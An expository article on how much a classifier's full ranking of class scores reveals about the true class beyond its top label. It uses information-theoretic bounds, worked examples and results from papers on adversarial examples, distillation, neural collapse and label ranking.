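# What a classifier's full ranking of class scores reveals about the true class

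## Class scores, their ranking, and what counts as leakage

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. A neural classifier uses a network of adjustable weights, and its last step produces a number, or score, for every class. Most applications keep only the class with the highest score, but the other scores also carry information. When a network mistakes a fox for a dog, "fox" often ranks second and "horse" far below, so someone who sees the full ranking can guess the true class better than someone who sees only "dog". The size of this advantage depends on the classifier and on whether someone has tampered with the input. Measuring it requires a few definitions from machine learning and information theory.

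### From scores to a ranking

The raw numbers are the *logits*. They can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A function named *softmax* turns them into positive numbers that sum to one: for class i with logit z_i, it computes exp(z_i) and divides by the sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j. Suppose a network with four classes receives a photograph of a fox and produces these invented scores:

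| Class | Logit | After softmax | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.66 | 1 |
| fox | 1 | 0.24 | 2 |
| cat | 0 | 0.09 | 3 |
| horse | −2 | 0.01 | 4 |

The *top label*, the class with the highest score, is "dog", which is wrong. The *score ranking* is the list dog, fox, cat, horse, without the numbers. Its second entry, "fox", is the *runner-up*. The photograph shows a fox, so the *true-class rank* is 2. *Top-k accuracy* is the share of inputs whose true-class rank is k or better, so this photograph counts as a failure for top-1 accuracy (the ordinary kind) and a success for top-2. Using the ranking doesn't require treating the scores as probabilities. People do treat the 0.24 for "fox" as a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that 24% of such photographs show foxes.

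Softmax never changes the order of the classes, because the exponential function is increasing and every class has the same divisor. A ranking made from logits is therefore the same as one made from exact probabilities. Softmax does lose any constant added to every logit. For example, adding 10 to all four logits leaves the softmax column unchanged, as well as the ranking. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) starts from this property of softmax.

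### Inputs altered on purpose

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. An *untargeted attack* accepts any wrong label, such as "dog" or "cat" for a fox, while a *targeted attack* aims at one chosen wrong label, such as "horse". A *minimal attack* seeks the smallest change that alters the top label, and an *adaptive attack* is designed by someone who knows the defence it faces. Success usually depends only on which class ranks first. If "dog" displaces "fox" at the top, an untargeted attack has succeeded, whether "fox" is now second or last. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) describes an untargeted attack that succeeds only when the true class is no longer in the first K places, and a targeted version that must fill all K places with classes the attacker chose.

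### Three outputs of growing detail

A classifier's owner can publish the top label alone, the score ranking, or the full scores. Real services often publish something in between. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) studies attackers who can only send queries and read the replies. In its "partial-information" setting, the reply gives probabilities for the top k classes. In its "label-only" setting, the reply is an ordered list of k labels without scores, or just the top label when k is 1. Its real-world example is the Google Cloud Vision API, an image-labelling service that returned scores for a varying number of top classes.

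Each of the three outputs contains the information in the one before it. Sorting the full scores gives the ranking, and the first entry in the ranking is the top label, but the top label is not enough to recover the ranking, nor the ranking to recover the scores. A reader with a richer output can make any guess about the true class that a reader with a poorer one could, by ignoring the extra information. The richer output is therefore always at least as useful, provided the reader uses it sensibly.

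A ranking can easily reveal more than the top label. Suppose two photographs are both labeled "dog", but one has the ranking dog, fox, cat, horse and the other has dog, cat, fox, horse. Only the rankings give a reader reason to suspect a fox in the first and a cat in the second. Full scores also show how close the classes are. Scores of 0.51 for dog and 0.48 for fox can produce the same ranking as scores of 0.97 and 0.02, but there is much more reason to suspect a fox in the first case.

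In a related setting, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, measured how the information in a model's output grows with the size of that output. They showed images to three vision-language models (networks that answer questions about pictures), asked whether some object was present, and requested a one-word reply. They then trained simple linear predictors to recover facts about the image from outputs of different sizes. The top two logits, for "yes" and "no", mostly held information relevant to the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. Longer lists of logits also revealed the object's size and material, which the question did not mention. The finding that larger outputs reveal more carries over to rankings of classes, but the numbers do not, because the secret here is a property of the picture and the predictors used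 the logits' values as well as their order.

Logits and probabilities are no longer fully equivalent once the probabilities are rounded. *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (2019) tracked 1,000 adversarial examples against ResNet-50, an image classifier, through 100 optimisation steps. The highest logit kept rising long after the matching softmax output had levelled off at its maximum. A service that reports 1.00 for one class and 0.00 for all the others in effect reveals only the top label, even if the underlying logits still contain a full ranking.

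### Entropy, mutual information and a definition

Information theory uses bits to compare how much information different outputs give. An outcome of probability p has a surprise of log2(1/p) bits, which is one bit for a fair coin toss, two bits for one of four equally likely classes, and close to zero for something almost certain. *Entropy*, written H, is the average surprise. Stanford's *EE376A Course Notes* start from this definition. If Y is the true class and there are C classes, H(Y) is highest, at log2(C), when all classes are equally common, and zero when only one class ever occurs.

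Witten (2018), in *A Mini-Introduction To Information Theory*, explains the next two quantities with a bad telephone line. Alice sends a string of letters and Bob mishears some of them. *Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about Alice's letter that remains, on average, after Bob has heard his version of it. *Mutual information*, written I, is the difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after, which is to say what Bob has learnt. For a classifier, the true class takes the place of Alice's letter and the published output takes the place of what Bob hears. Witten also proves that a person who observes two things learns at least as much about a third as a person who observes only one of them. This turns the argument about discarding the surplus into an inequality. With T for the top label, R for the ranking and S for the full scores:

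I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; R) ≤ I(Y; S)

The gap between the first two terms is the quantity of interest. *Quantum Shannon Theory* (2016) defines *conditional mutual information* as just such a gap: what two observations together reveal, minus what one of them reveals alone. Because the ranking already contains the top label, *leakage beyond the top label* comes out as

I(Y; R | T) = I(Y; R) − I(Y; T) = H(Y | T) − H(Y | R).

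The leakage is the uncertainty about the true class that remains once the top label is known, H(Y | T), minus the uncertainty that remains once the whole ranking is known. It cannot be negative or exceed H(Y | T). If a classifier never errs, the top label already gives the true class, so the full ranking leaks nothing more.

Leakage is an average over a population of inputs, so it depends on both the classifier and the population. The same network can have different leakage on ordinary photographs than on photographs that an attacker has altered, because the attack changes how rankings relate to true classes.

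### What the true-class rank reveals

Computing H(Y | R) directly requires estimating how often each class is the true one under every possible ranking. This is manageable for four classes, which have 24 rankings, but ten classes have 3,628,800, and no test set is large enough for that. We can avoid this problem by using the rank of the true class, K.

Once a reader holds the ranking, K and Y determine each other: the class in place K is the true class, and the place of the true class is K. The uncertainty about one is therefore the uncertainty about the other, H(Y | R) = H(K | R). Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, so H(K | R) ≤ H(K). Put together,

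H(Y | R) ≤ H(K).

The right-hand side needs only C frequencies, the same ones that give top-k accuracy.

Shannon used this idea in 1951, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, when he had a person guess an unfamiliar text letter by letter and recorded how many guesses each letter took. In one passage of 102 symbols, the guesser was right on the first attempt 79 times and on the second 8 times; only 8 symbols took more than five. Shannon pointed out that an identical twin of the guesser could recover the whole text from the guess numbers alone by making the same guesses. The entropy of the guess numbers is therefore an upper bound on the entropy of the text, however badly the person guesses. For a classifier, the ranking is the order of guesses and the true-class rank is the guess number, so anyone who has the ranking can, like the twin, recover the true class from its rank.

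A four-class classifier might rank the true class first for 70% of inputs, second for 20%, third for 6% and last for 4%.

| True-class rank | Share of inputs | Surprise in bits | Share × surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 4.06 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 4.64 | 0.19 |

The last column adds up to about 1.25 bits, so a reader of the ranking has at most that much uncertainty left. If a reader sees only the top label, and every top label is right 70% of the time with errors spread evenly over the other three classes (10% each), the remaining uncertainty is about 1.36 bits. The ranking adds at least the difference, 0.10 bits per input.

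The ranking saves only 0.10 bits on average because most inputs need no correction. Both totals include the same 0.88 bits of uncertainty about whether the top label is right, so they differ only in what happens when it is wrong. Without the ranking, the three remaining classes are equally likely, which gives log2(3), or 1.58 bits. With the ranking, the true class is second in two thirds of the errors, third in a fifth and last in the rest, which gives 1.24 bits. The ranking therefore saves 0.34 bits per error, and errors make up 30% of inputs, so the average saving is 0.10 bits. If an attacker made every input an error without changing these proportions, the average would rise to 0.34 bits. If the attacker always left the true class in second place, the ranking would leak all 1.58 bits, and a reader who knew this could recover the true class after every attack.

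The same saving can be measured in guesses. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) cites earlier work on the guessing problem for the result that the best way to find an unknown value by asking "is it this one?" is to try the candidates from most to least probable. The expected number of guesses is then the average rank of the true value. In the four-class case, a reader who works down the ranking needs 1.44 guesses on average, while a reader who has only the top label, and must try the other three classes in arbitrary order, needs 1.60.

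### How far to trust the bound

Real errors are not spread evenly across classes, so the example's weak point is its assumption that they are. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) averaged the logits of correctly classified images for each class, ordered the other classes by those averages, and checked which of them the networks chose when they misclassified an image. The networks most often chose classes with high average logits, on both natural and adversarial images. If foxes are regularly misclassified as dogs and horses hardly ever are, the label "dog" alone already hints at a fox, so that information should not be credited to the ranking.

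A high true-class rank does not prove that the ranking leaks information beyond the top label. If the four-class network always lists the other classes in the same order after a given top label, "dog" might always be followed by fox, cat and horse. The true class could still be at ranks 1 to 4 for 70, 20, 6 and 4% of inputs under every top label, which gives a top-2 accuracy of 90%. But anyone who knows these fixed orders can reconstruct the whole ranking from the top label, so leakage beyond that label is exactly zero. To establish leakage, one also has to know how far the top label alone narrows down the true class, which means tabulating how often each true class occurs under each top label and computing H(Y | T) from the table.

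The bound can also be too low, because it uses only the true class's place in the ranking. For example, the order dog, horse, cat, fox might appear almost only when the network is badly confused, so seeing that order would be evidence that "dog" may be wrong. Such signals lower H(Y | R) below H(K), which makes the true leakage larger than the calculated minimum.

Shannon also found a lower limit on the entropy. For an ideal guesser, who always names candidates in order of their actual probability, the entropy is at least the sum of i × (q_i − q_{i+1}) × log2(i), where q_i is the share of cases solved at guess i and the share after the last guess counts as zero. In the four-class example, this sum is 0.70 bits. An ideal ranking would leave between 0.70 and 1.25 bits of uncertainty, and with evenly spread errors the leakage would be between 0.10 and 0.66 bits per input. According to Mahoney's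 commentary on Shannon's experiment, the entropy would equal the lower limit only if every case were a toss-up among some number of equally likely candidates, and the upper limit only if all cases were equally hard. Real inputs fit neither description, so the true entropy should lie between the two limits.

Real classifiers may not rank classes ideally. *Express Your Doubts* (2025), a paper about reading probabilities out of language models, argues that a model built for prediction offers no guarantee about anything below its top answer. If that is right, the 0.70 figure is not well supported for a real network. The upper bound of 1.25 is unaffected, because its derivation doesn't assume a good ranking.

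One can tighten the upper bound by training a second model to predict the true class from the ranking and measuring its *log loss*, the average surprise of the true class under the probabilities the model assigns. Apart from sampling error, the log loss cannot fall below H(Y | R). The figure of 1.25 bits is the log loss of a crude model that assigns 70% to the top-ranked class, 20% to the second, and so on, regardless of which classes they are. A model that also uses the class names may have a lower log loss, and each bit of reduction is leakage that the crude model missed.

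Failing to get a lower log loss would prove little, because a different attacker might succeed. *TEMPER* (2026), which uses log loss to measure what face-recognition data reveal about personal attributes, notes that a result near zero for one of its attackers shows only that this attacker does no better than someone who knows only how common each class is.

### A measure for single inputs

Entropies describe whole populations. A simpler measure for a single input comes from work on extracting secrets from language models. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) planted invented secrets in training text, such as the sentence "The random number is 281265017", and then ranked all possible completions by how likely the trained model made them. The planted number ranked first out of a billion. The paper's measure, *exposure*, is based on how much the model's ranking reduces the guessing needed to find a secret.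 Finding one secret among N equally likely candidates takes about N/2 guesses without the model, and as many guesses as the secret's rank with it. Exposure is the logarithm of the ratio of these two numbers, with a constant dropped, which gives log2(N) − log2(rank). For the planted number, that is about 30 bits.

Later papers have continued to use this measure. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) used it to evaluate attacks in which the attacker first inserts their own text into the training data. With 64 inserted sentences, the median number of guesses needed to find a six-digit secret fell from 9,018 to 230, a gain of a little over 5 bits on this scale. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) uses the same formula to audit models that predict people's movements.

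For a classifier with C classes, the formula becomes log2(C) − log2(true-class rank). With four classes, first place gives 2 bits, second place 1 bit, third place 0.42 bits and last place 0 bits. The values depend on the number of classes, as *The Secret Sharer* stresses for secrets. Second place among 1,000 classes gives almost 9 bits, which is reasonable because the ranking places the true class above 998 others.

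Averages of this figure can mislead. In the four-class example the average is 1.62 bits, but 1.40 of those come from inputs whose top label is already right, so most of the average is unrelated to leakage beyond the top label. A randomly shuffled ranking would still average 0.85 bits. The formula works well for comparing two inputs, or one input before and after an attack, but it can't replace I(Y; R | T).

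### Other things that go by the name of leakage

Three related problems are described in similar terms. In membership inference, as Tramèr and colleagues describe it, an adversary wants to know whether a given example was in the training set, and the example's correct class may be public. Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, recover the hidden labels of a test set by submitting specially built predictions and working backwards from the loss that the evaluator reports, which requires no classifier. In the "label leaking" of *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an attacker uses the true label to build an adversarial example, which leaves traces of that label in the input.

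## Why the true class ranks high when the classifier makes an ordinary mistake

When a classifier mislabels an input that nobody has tampered with, the true class is often close behind the top label. The usual explanation starts from the way people train networks:

1. Most classifiers learn by minimising a quantity named cross-entropy, which is lowest when the softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities.
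2. Sorting the classes by those probabilities gives the best possible set of k guesses, for every k.
3. A trained network approximates those probabilities.
4. So when the top label is wrong, the true class should be near the top of the ranking.

Steps 1 and 2 are theorems. Step 3 is an empirical claim that is only partly true, and step 4 requires the extra assumption that most of the probability falls on a few classes.

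### What cross-entropy training aims at

The true class probabilities of an input are the shares of each class among all inputs that look exactly like it. Of all the photographs with a certain blurred shape, perhaps 50% show dogs, 30% foxes, 15% cats and 5% horses. Cross-entropy is another name for log loss. If the true probabilities are p_i and the network outputs q_i, the average loss on such photographs is

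Σ p_i log2(1/q_i) = H(p) + Σ p_i log2(p_i/q_i).

The network cannot change H(p), the entropy of the true probabilities. The other term is zero when every q_i equals p_i and positive otherwise, so the true probabilities are the best possible output.

The order of the classes below the top label affects this loss. A network that outputs the exact probabilities for the blurred photograph has an average loss of 1.65 bits. A network that swaps the probabilities for fox and cat still has "dog" as its top label, but its average loss is 1.80 bits.

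No single training example contains that order, though. *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification* (Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow, 2026) gives the training step, in which the push on each class is its target minus its current softmax output. The target is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other. A photograph labelled "dog" therefore pushes "dog" up and all the other classes down, but its label doesn't show that a fox resembles a dog more than a horse does. The network can learn this only from similar photographs labelled "fox".

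The argument has a gap because the theorem constrains the order of the classes below the top one only where some ambiguity remains. If a photograph is clear enough to settle the class, every other class has a true probability of zero, and any order among them is equally correct. Some ambiguity can come from the network, however. If its features are too coarse to separate two kinds of photograph, it achieves its lowest loss by outputting the mix of classes across both kinds, and that mix has an order even when a person could tell every photograph apart.

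### The best order of guesses

The chance that k guesses include the true class is the sum of their probabilities, so the best k guesses are the k most probable classes. Ranking the classes by probability therefore gives the best guesses for every k. For the blurred photograph, the true class is the first guess in 50% of cases, among the first two in 80% and among the first three in 95%. When the first guess, "dog", is wrong, the true class is fox in 60% of cases (0.30 out of the remaining 0.50), cat in 30% and horse in 10%.

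Even the best ranking can be poor. If the probabilities were 28% for dog and 24% for each of the other three classes, the runner-up would be correct in only a third of the errors, no better than a random guess among those three. When the top label is wrong, the true class ranks second or third only if few classes are plausible.

However, the ranking can be right even if the probabilities are inaccurate, as long as their order is correct. Many networks are overconfident, and a common remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same number before softmax. This changes the probabilities but not their order. An overconfident network can therefore have an ideal ranking, so evidence that its probabilities are too extreme is not evidence against step 4.

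### How often the true class is close behind

Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues (2022), in *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks*, tested three image classifiers on Places365, a collection of photographs sorted into 365 kinds of scene. The last column below is calculated from their figures for unaltered images.

| Network | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Errors with the true class in places 2 to 5 |
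|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 46.76% | 77.66% | 58% |
| ResNet-18 | 52.67% | 83.28% | 65% |
| ResNet-50 | 54.25% | 84.98% | 67% |

ResNet-50 mislabels 45.75% of the images. In about 67% of those errors (30.73% of all images), the true scene ranks second to fifth. A random ordering of the other 364 scenes would put the true one in those four places in only 1.1% of errors. Some of these errors may be matters of opinion, since one photograph can fit several scene labels.

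The same figures limit how much uncertainty the ranking leaves about the true scene. Every scene is equally common in the test images, so a person who has seen no output has log2(365), or 8.5 bits, of uncertainty. A person who sees ResNet-50's full ranking has at most about 3.3 bits left. This is the entropy of the true class's rank when it is spread as evenly as the figures allow, with the true scene falling evenly within places 2 to 5 and evenly over the 360 places below them. A person who sees only the top label would have about 4.9 bits left if every label were right equally often and errors fell evenly on all other scenes. On that assumption, the ranking adds at least 1.6 bits per image. Real errors are less evenly spread, so the top label alone already provides part of the 1.6 bits.

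Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Confidence-Ordering Reversal Under Contextual Priors in Neural Decoding*, trained networks on a harder task: matching recordings of brain activity to the speech a person was hearing, with 1,464 candidate segments to choose from. The top candidate was right 44.42% of the time, not far below AlexNet on Places365. But the correct segment was in places 2 to 5 in only 38% of the errors, though this is still far above the 0.3% expected from a random order. Classifiers with similar top-1 accuracy can evidently produce quite different rankings.

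### When most errors are swaps of the top two

Kühn and colleagues worked out what errors look like in a classifier simple enough to solve mathematically. A fixed "teacher" has one set of weights per class and labels each input with its highest-scoring class. A "student" of the same form trains on those labels with cross-entropy. Late in training, the student's score for class a behaves like

u_a + σ z_a,

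apart from a common scale and shift that do not affect the order. Here u_a is the teacher's score, z_a is random noise with a standard normal distribution, and σ is the size of the leftover noise relative to what the student has learned.

The student makes an error when the noise changes which class comes first. The teacher's runner-up can overtake the true class only if the teacher's two highest scores lie within roughly σ of each other, which has a probability proportional to σ. For a third class to overtake the true one, three scores must lie that close together, which has a probability of at most a constant times σ². When σ is small, almost every error therefore leaves the true class in second place. With three classes, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.48σ, or 4.8% when σ is 0.1.

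Such swaps leak as much as they can in this model, because all its classes are interchangeable and a wrong top label gives no hint about which other class is the true one. With C classes, a reader who learns only that the top label is wrong still faces log2(C − 1) bits of uncertainty. As σ shrinks, learning the runner-up removes nearly all of that uncertainty.

The derivation needs strong assumptions:

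- The student has a single layer of weights on top of fixed features.
- The teacher's weight vectors are equally long and perpendicular to each other.
- Inputs follow a normal distribution, and their number of dimensions tends to infinity.
- Labels contain no noise, and every training step uses fresh examples.
- The student's weights treat all classes symmetrically.

It also describes a limit that real training approaches slowly. At a constant learning rate, σ is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, so halving σ requires training for eight times as long.

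In simulations with three classes, the error rate followed the theory. It still roughly did when Kühn and colleagues replaced the artificial inputs with a pretrained network's features of real images but kept the teacher's labels. With the images' real labels, the error rate levelled off much earlier. They suggest that noisy labels, irreducible ambiguity or a mismatch between model and data could dominate at that point, and the theory gives no reason to expect swaps among such errors. A ResNet-50 that mislabels 46% of Places365 is also far from the small-noise case. The rise from 58% to 67% between AlexNet and ResNet-50 is in the expected direction, but three networks of different designs are weak evidence.

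### Dark knowledge and what it consists of

A different kind of evidence comes from distillation, in which one network (again called the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of another (the teacher). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, argued that much of what a teacher has learned lies in the relative sizes of its very small outputs. The teacher may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. In an experiment with handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single offset for that class, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It could only have learned about 3s from the teacher's scores on pictures of other digits. Researchers call this information *dark knowledge*.

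A student might also gain from a teacher's outputs because they soften the training targets, or because they reduce the weight of examples on which the teacher is unsure. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* attributes both explanations to earlier work. In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) randomly permuted all of the teacher's outputs except the highest. This preserves the top label, its confidence and the set of remaining values, but removes the information about which wrong class had which value. Their students generally still outperformed the teacher, so a good part of distillation's benefit to ordinary accuracy does not depend on the order of the wrong classes.

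The order matters far more for robustness, the ability to classify correctly under attack. *Understanding the Logit Distributions* trained a student to copy the logits of a teacher that had been trained on adversarial examples. The student trained only on clean images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The researchers altered the teacher's logits in several ways before the student copied them.

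| Logits the student copied | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits, unchanged | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| All but the highest permuted | 77.6% | 13.3% |
| The same, with the teacher's mistakes corrected | 92.1% | 0.1% |
| Teacher's values in an ordinary network's class order | 87.9% | 0.0% |

Permuting the lower logits removed more than half of the student's robustness without reducing its accuracy on clean images. Leaving the three highest logits in place preserved almost 80% of the robustness, and leaving seven preserved 99%, so classes well below the top of the ranking also carried information. The 13.3% that remained after the full permutation came mostly from the 19.6% of training images that the teacher got wrong. On those images the top label was a plausible wrong class, and when the researchers swapped its logit with the correct class's, the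 robustness disappeared. The last row is the most direct test of order, because the student copied the robust teacher's exact values, but with those values assigned to classes in an ordinary network's order.

However, a student's robustness is different from leakage about the true class. A random permutation also destroys both the order that usually follows a given top label and the order specific to one image, and only the image-specific order can leak anything beyond the top label.

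A network trained with label smoothing, a common technique, can have accurate top labels and still lose dark knowledge. Smoothing takes a small part of the labelled class's target of 1 and divides it evenly among all classes. In theory this leaves the order intact. With 10% smoothing, the best output for the blurred photograph changes from 50, 30, 15 and 5% to 47.5, 29.5, 16 and 7%. Yet Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that distillation worked much less well with teachers trained this way, even though smoothing often improved the teachers' own accuracy. Smoothing drew the features of training images from the same class into tight clusters, and the logits lost information about how an image resembled other classes.

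The theory and the experiment differ because a real training set is finite. Each photograph usually appears with one label, and label smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target. A network flexible enough to fit every training image can therefore reduce its loss by giving the wrong classes equal scores, instead of learning how often each class occurs among similar photographs. Whether step 3 holds below the top label depends on how the network is trained, and top-1 accuracy is a poor guide to whether it does.

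### Orders that depend only on the top label

The most serious objection to reading anything into the ranking is that real networks may behave like the earlier four-class example, in which a fixed order follows each top label. A ranking can only leak as much beyond the top label as it varies once that label is known:

I(Y; R | T) ≤ H(R | T).

The Places365 figures do not measure this variation, so they cannot answer the objection.

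*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) assumes that such habits exist and uses them to detect inputs that belong to none of the known classes. For each class, the method takes the training images that a network correctly assigned to it, counts how often each other class appears in each place in the ranking, and computes the single order that best fits the counts. In the paper's invented four-class example, one class is the runner-up in 80% of images and each of the other two in 10%. The entropy of the runner-up is 0.92 bits, compared with 1.58 if all three were equally common, so the runner-up's identity can reveal at most 0.92 bits per input on average.

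Denipitiyage and colleagues found that networks given ordinary cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 were only weakly consistent with the typical orders. They then trained with an added loss that rewards the typical order, based on the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. With this loss, when all earlier places matched the typical order, the chance that the next place also matched rose above 84%. Training this way also reduces what the ranking can reveal about the true class. Under ordinary training, the weak consistency leaves room for the ranking to reveal something about the true class, although some of the variation could be noise.

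The tendency to confuse particular classes supports the objection. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025) reports that its digit classifier tended to mistake an 8 for a 6 or a 9, and a 3 for a 2, a 5 or a 9. A wrong label of "9" therefore hints at 3 or 8 even without the runner-up. The class averages described earlier also support the objection, since they predicted the errors of both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

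There is also evidence that rankings contain information about individual images. *Understanding the Logit Distributions* measured agreement between rankings by counting the classes they shared in their first few places. Adversarially trained networks that started from different random weights agreed closely when they ranked the same image. Their rankings of different images from the same class agreed less, and less than those of ordinary networks did. Because separately trained networks reproduced the differences between images, those differences are not noise, and the rankings do depend on the particular image. In ordinary networks the order followed the class more closely, so the objection has more force there. Neither result shows how much of the image-specific information concerns the true class rather than, for example, the background.

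### Neural collapse

A related objection is that long training may erase the order. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse During the Terminal Phase of Deep Learning Training*, studied networks that kept training after they had fitted all their training labels. The features of all training images in a class converged to a single point, the class mean. These means became equally far apart, and the output weights lined up with them. In the limit, a training image has one high logit and all its other logits are equal, so the other classes have no order.

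Sikar and colleagues averaged their digit classifier's softmax outputs over the correctly classified training images of each digit, then measured the distances between the ten averages. The distances ranged from 1.368 to 1.402, close to the maximum possible for probabilities, √2 (about 1.414), so each average had one value near one and nine near zero. This does not prove that the lower logits were tied, because outputs of 0.001 and 0.0001 are both close to zero but still have a definite order.

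The ranking can still be informative for new images even after complete collapse on the training images. Suppose four classes (cat, dog, fox and horse) have fully collapsed geometry, scaled so that each class mean gives a logit of 1 for its own class and −1/3 for each of the others. If a new photograph of a fox has features that are 60% of the dog mean plus 40% of the fox mean, its logits are 0.47 for dog, 0.20 for fox, and −0.33 for both cat and horse. The classifier wrongly picks dog, but fox ranks second. Because collapse has made the other three classes equally close to dog, fox's second place comes entirely from the photograph.

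This works only if misclassified inputs lie between class means. If a fox's features landed exactly on the dog mean, the other three classes would tie and the ranking would reveal nothing about the true class. Confident errors are therefore the ones to worry about under collapse.

### Errors deep in the ranking

The true scene ranks below fifth in a third of ResNet-50's errors on Places365 and in 42% of AlexNet's. Zhang and Liu break down the errors on their brain recordings in more detail. The percentages below cover about 120,000 errors, pooled from three separately trained networks.

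| Place of the correct segment | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| 2–3 | 27% |
| 4–5 | 11% |
| 6–10 | 14% |
| 11–20 | 13% |
| 21–50 | 14% |
| below 50 | 21% |

In more than a third of these errors, the correct segment ranks below 20th place. One possible cause is that the recording fits many segments about equally well, in which case even the best possible ranking would often place the correct one low. Another is that the network ranks the segments badly, in which case a better network would help. The second cause is plausible here because none of the test segments appeared in training, so the networks could not learn which of them are easily confused.

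Extra evidence rarely corrected deep errors, in which the right segment ranked below 20th place. Zhang and Liu raised accuracy from 44.42% to 58.82% by adding a bonus to each segment's score according to how well the preceding recordings fitted the sentence that segment came from. The right segment had started in the first five places in 84.8% of the corrected errors and in the first ten in 96.3%. The bonus corrected only 179 of the 41,508 deep errors, so their share of all errors rose from 35% to 46.6%.

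The gap between the top two scores helped identify which errors the bonus could correct. When the right segment started in second or third place, the bonus corrected 78% of the errors in the quarter with the narrowest gaps and 39% in the quarter with the widest. Someone with only the ranking cannot tell these two groups apart.

A ranking can still be informative when the true class is far from first. On the exposure scale, a true class ranked 40th out of 1,464 scores 5.2 bits, more than the 3.3 bits for one ranked first out of ten.

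## The label-ranking view: a classifier as a predictor of an order over classes

A network that learns to name one class also ranks all the classes as a by-product. In *label ranking*, a branch of machine learning, the ranking itself is the prediction. *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2008) defines the task as learning a function that ranks a fixed set of labels for every input. The training data are *pairwise preferences*, each putting one label above another for one input. The preferences for an input may be incomplete, and some may contradict each other.

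A preference in this sense need not involve anyone's taste. In one of their experiments, the inputs were evolutionary profiles of yeast genes, and the task was to rank several points in time by how active the gene was at each. They also count "more probable than" as a preference, and this is the reading that suits a classifier. "Fox above cat" means that the photograph is more likely to show a fox than a cat.

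### What one class label implies about the order

If the classes are fox, dog, cat and horse, labeling a photograph "fox" implies three preferences: fox above dog, fox above cat and fox above horse. With C classes, a label implies C − 1 preferences, each ranking the correct class above a wrong one. A complete ranking orders all C(C − 1)/2 pairs, including pairs of wrong classes. The label therefore supplies three of the six pairs for four classes, but only 364 of 66,430 for the 365 scene classes of Places365.

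The same translation works when an input has several correct labels, since each correct label ranks above each incorrect one. The ranking alone doesn't show where the correct labels end, so *Multilabel Classification via Calibrated Label Ranking* (Fürnkranz et al., 2008) adds an artificial label to mark the boundary.

Any order among the wrong classes has to come from other examples. Ranking by pairwise comparison, a method proposed by Hüllermeier and colleagues, shows this most clearly. It trains a separate two-class model for every pair of labels, using only the examples that show which of the two ranks higher. The fox–cat model, for instance, learns only from photographs of foxes and cats. For a new photograph, every model casts a full or fractional vote, depending on its confidence, and the labels are sorted by their totals. The fox–cat model therefore votes even on a photograph of a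 dog, though it was trained on none. That vote is informative only if the features that separate foxes from cats are also meaningful in a picture of a dog.

Separately trained pair models can produce cycles, such as dog above fox, fox above cat and cat above dog. A softmax classifier instead gives each class one score and sorts the scores, so its order has no cycles, though it can still be wrong.

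### Ranking error and position error

How wrong a predicted order is depends on how it will be used. Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz (2005), in *Learning Label Preferences*, distinguish two measures. *Ranking error* is the distance between the predicted order and a complete correct order. *Position error* depends only on where the predicted order places the one correct label. Suppose the correct order for a photograph of a fox is fox, dog, cat, horse. The table shows the errors of three predictions, using two common distances for the ranking error.

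| Predicted order | Pairs in the wrong order | Sum of squared shifts in place | Place of "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, fox, cat, horse | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| fox, dog, horse, cat | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| fox, horse, cat, dog | 3 | 8 | 1 |

A swap at the top of the order adds as much ranking error as a swap at the bottom, so the first two predictions tie on that measure. The last two tie on position error, although one of them has every wrong class out of order.

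Hüllermeier and Fürnkranz describe position error as the number of wrong guesses before the correct label, but they formally define it as the label's position in the ranking, which is one higher. This position is the true-class rank, so its average is the average number of guesses calculated earlier. The average can be computed from top-k accuracy by adding one to the sum of the failure rates for k = 1, 2 and so on (1 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 1.44 in the four-class example).

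A classifier can make fewer errors than another and still rank the true class lower on average. With four classes, a classifier that puts the true class first in 80% of cases and last in the rest has an average position error of 1.6. One that puts it first in only 70% of cases but second in the rest has an average of 1.3.

The two measures can also favour different orders for the same input. Suppose that three complete orders of the labels A, B and C are possible:

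- A, B, C with probability 40%
- B, C, A with probability 35%
- C, B, A with probability 25%

If the label in first place is the target, the order A, B, C minimises the average position error, because A is the most likely target and C the least likely. But A comes last in 60% of cases. Hüllermeier and colleagues prove that sorting labels by average place minimises the expected squared distance. The average places are 2.2 for A, 1.65 for B and 2.15 for C, so the best order by that measure is B, C, A.

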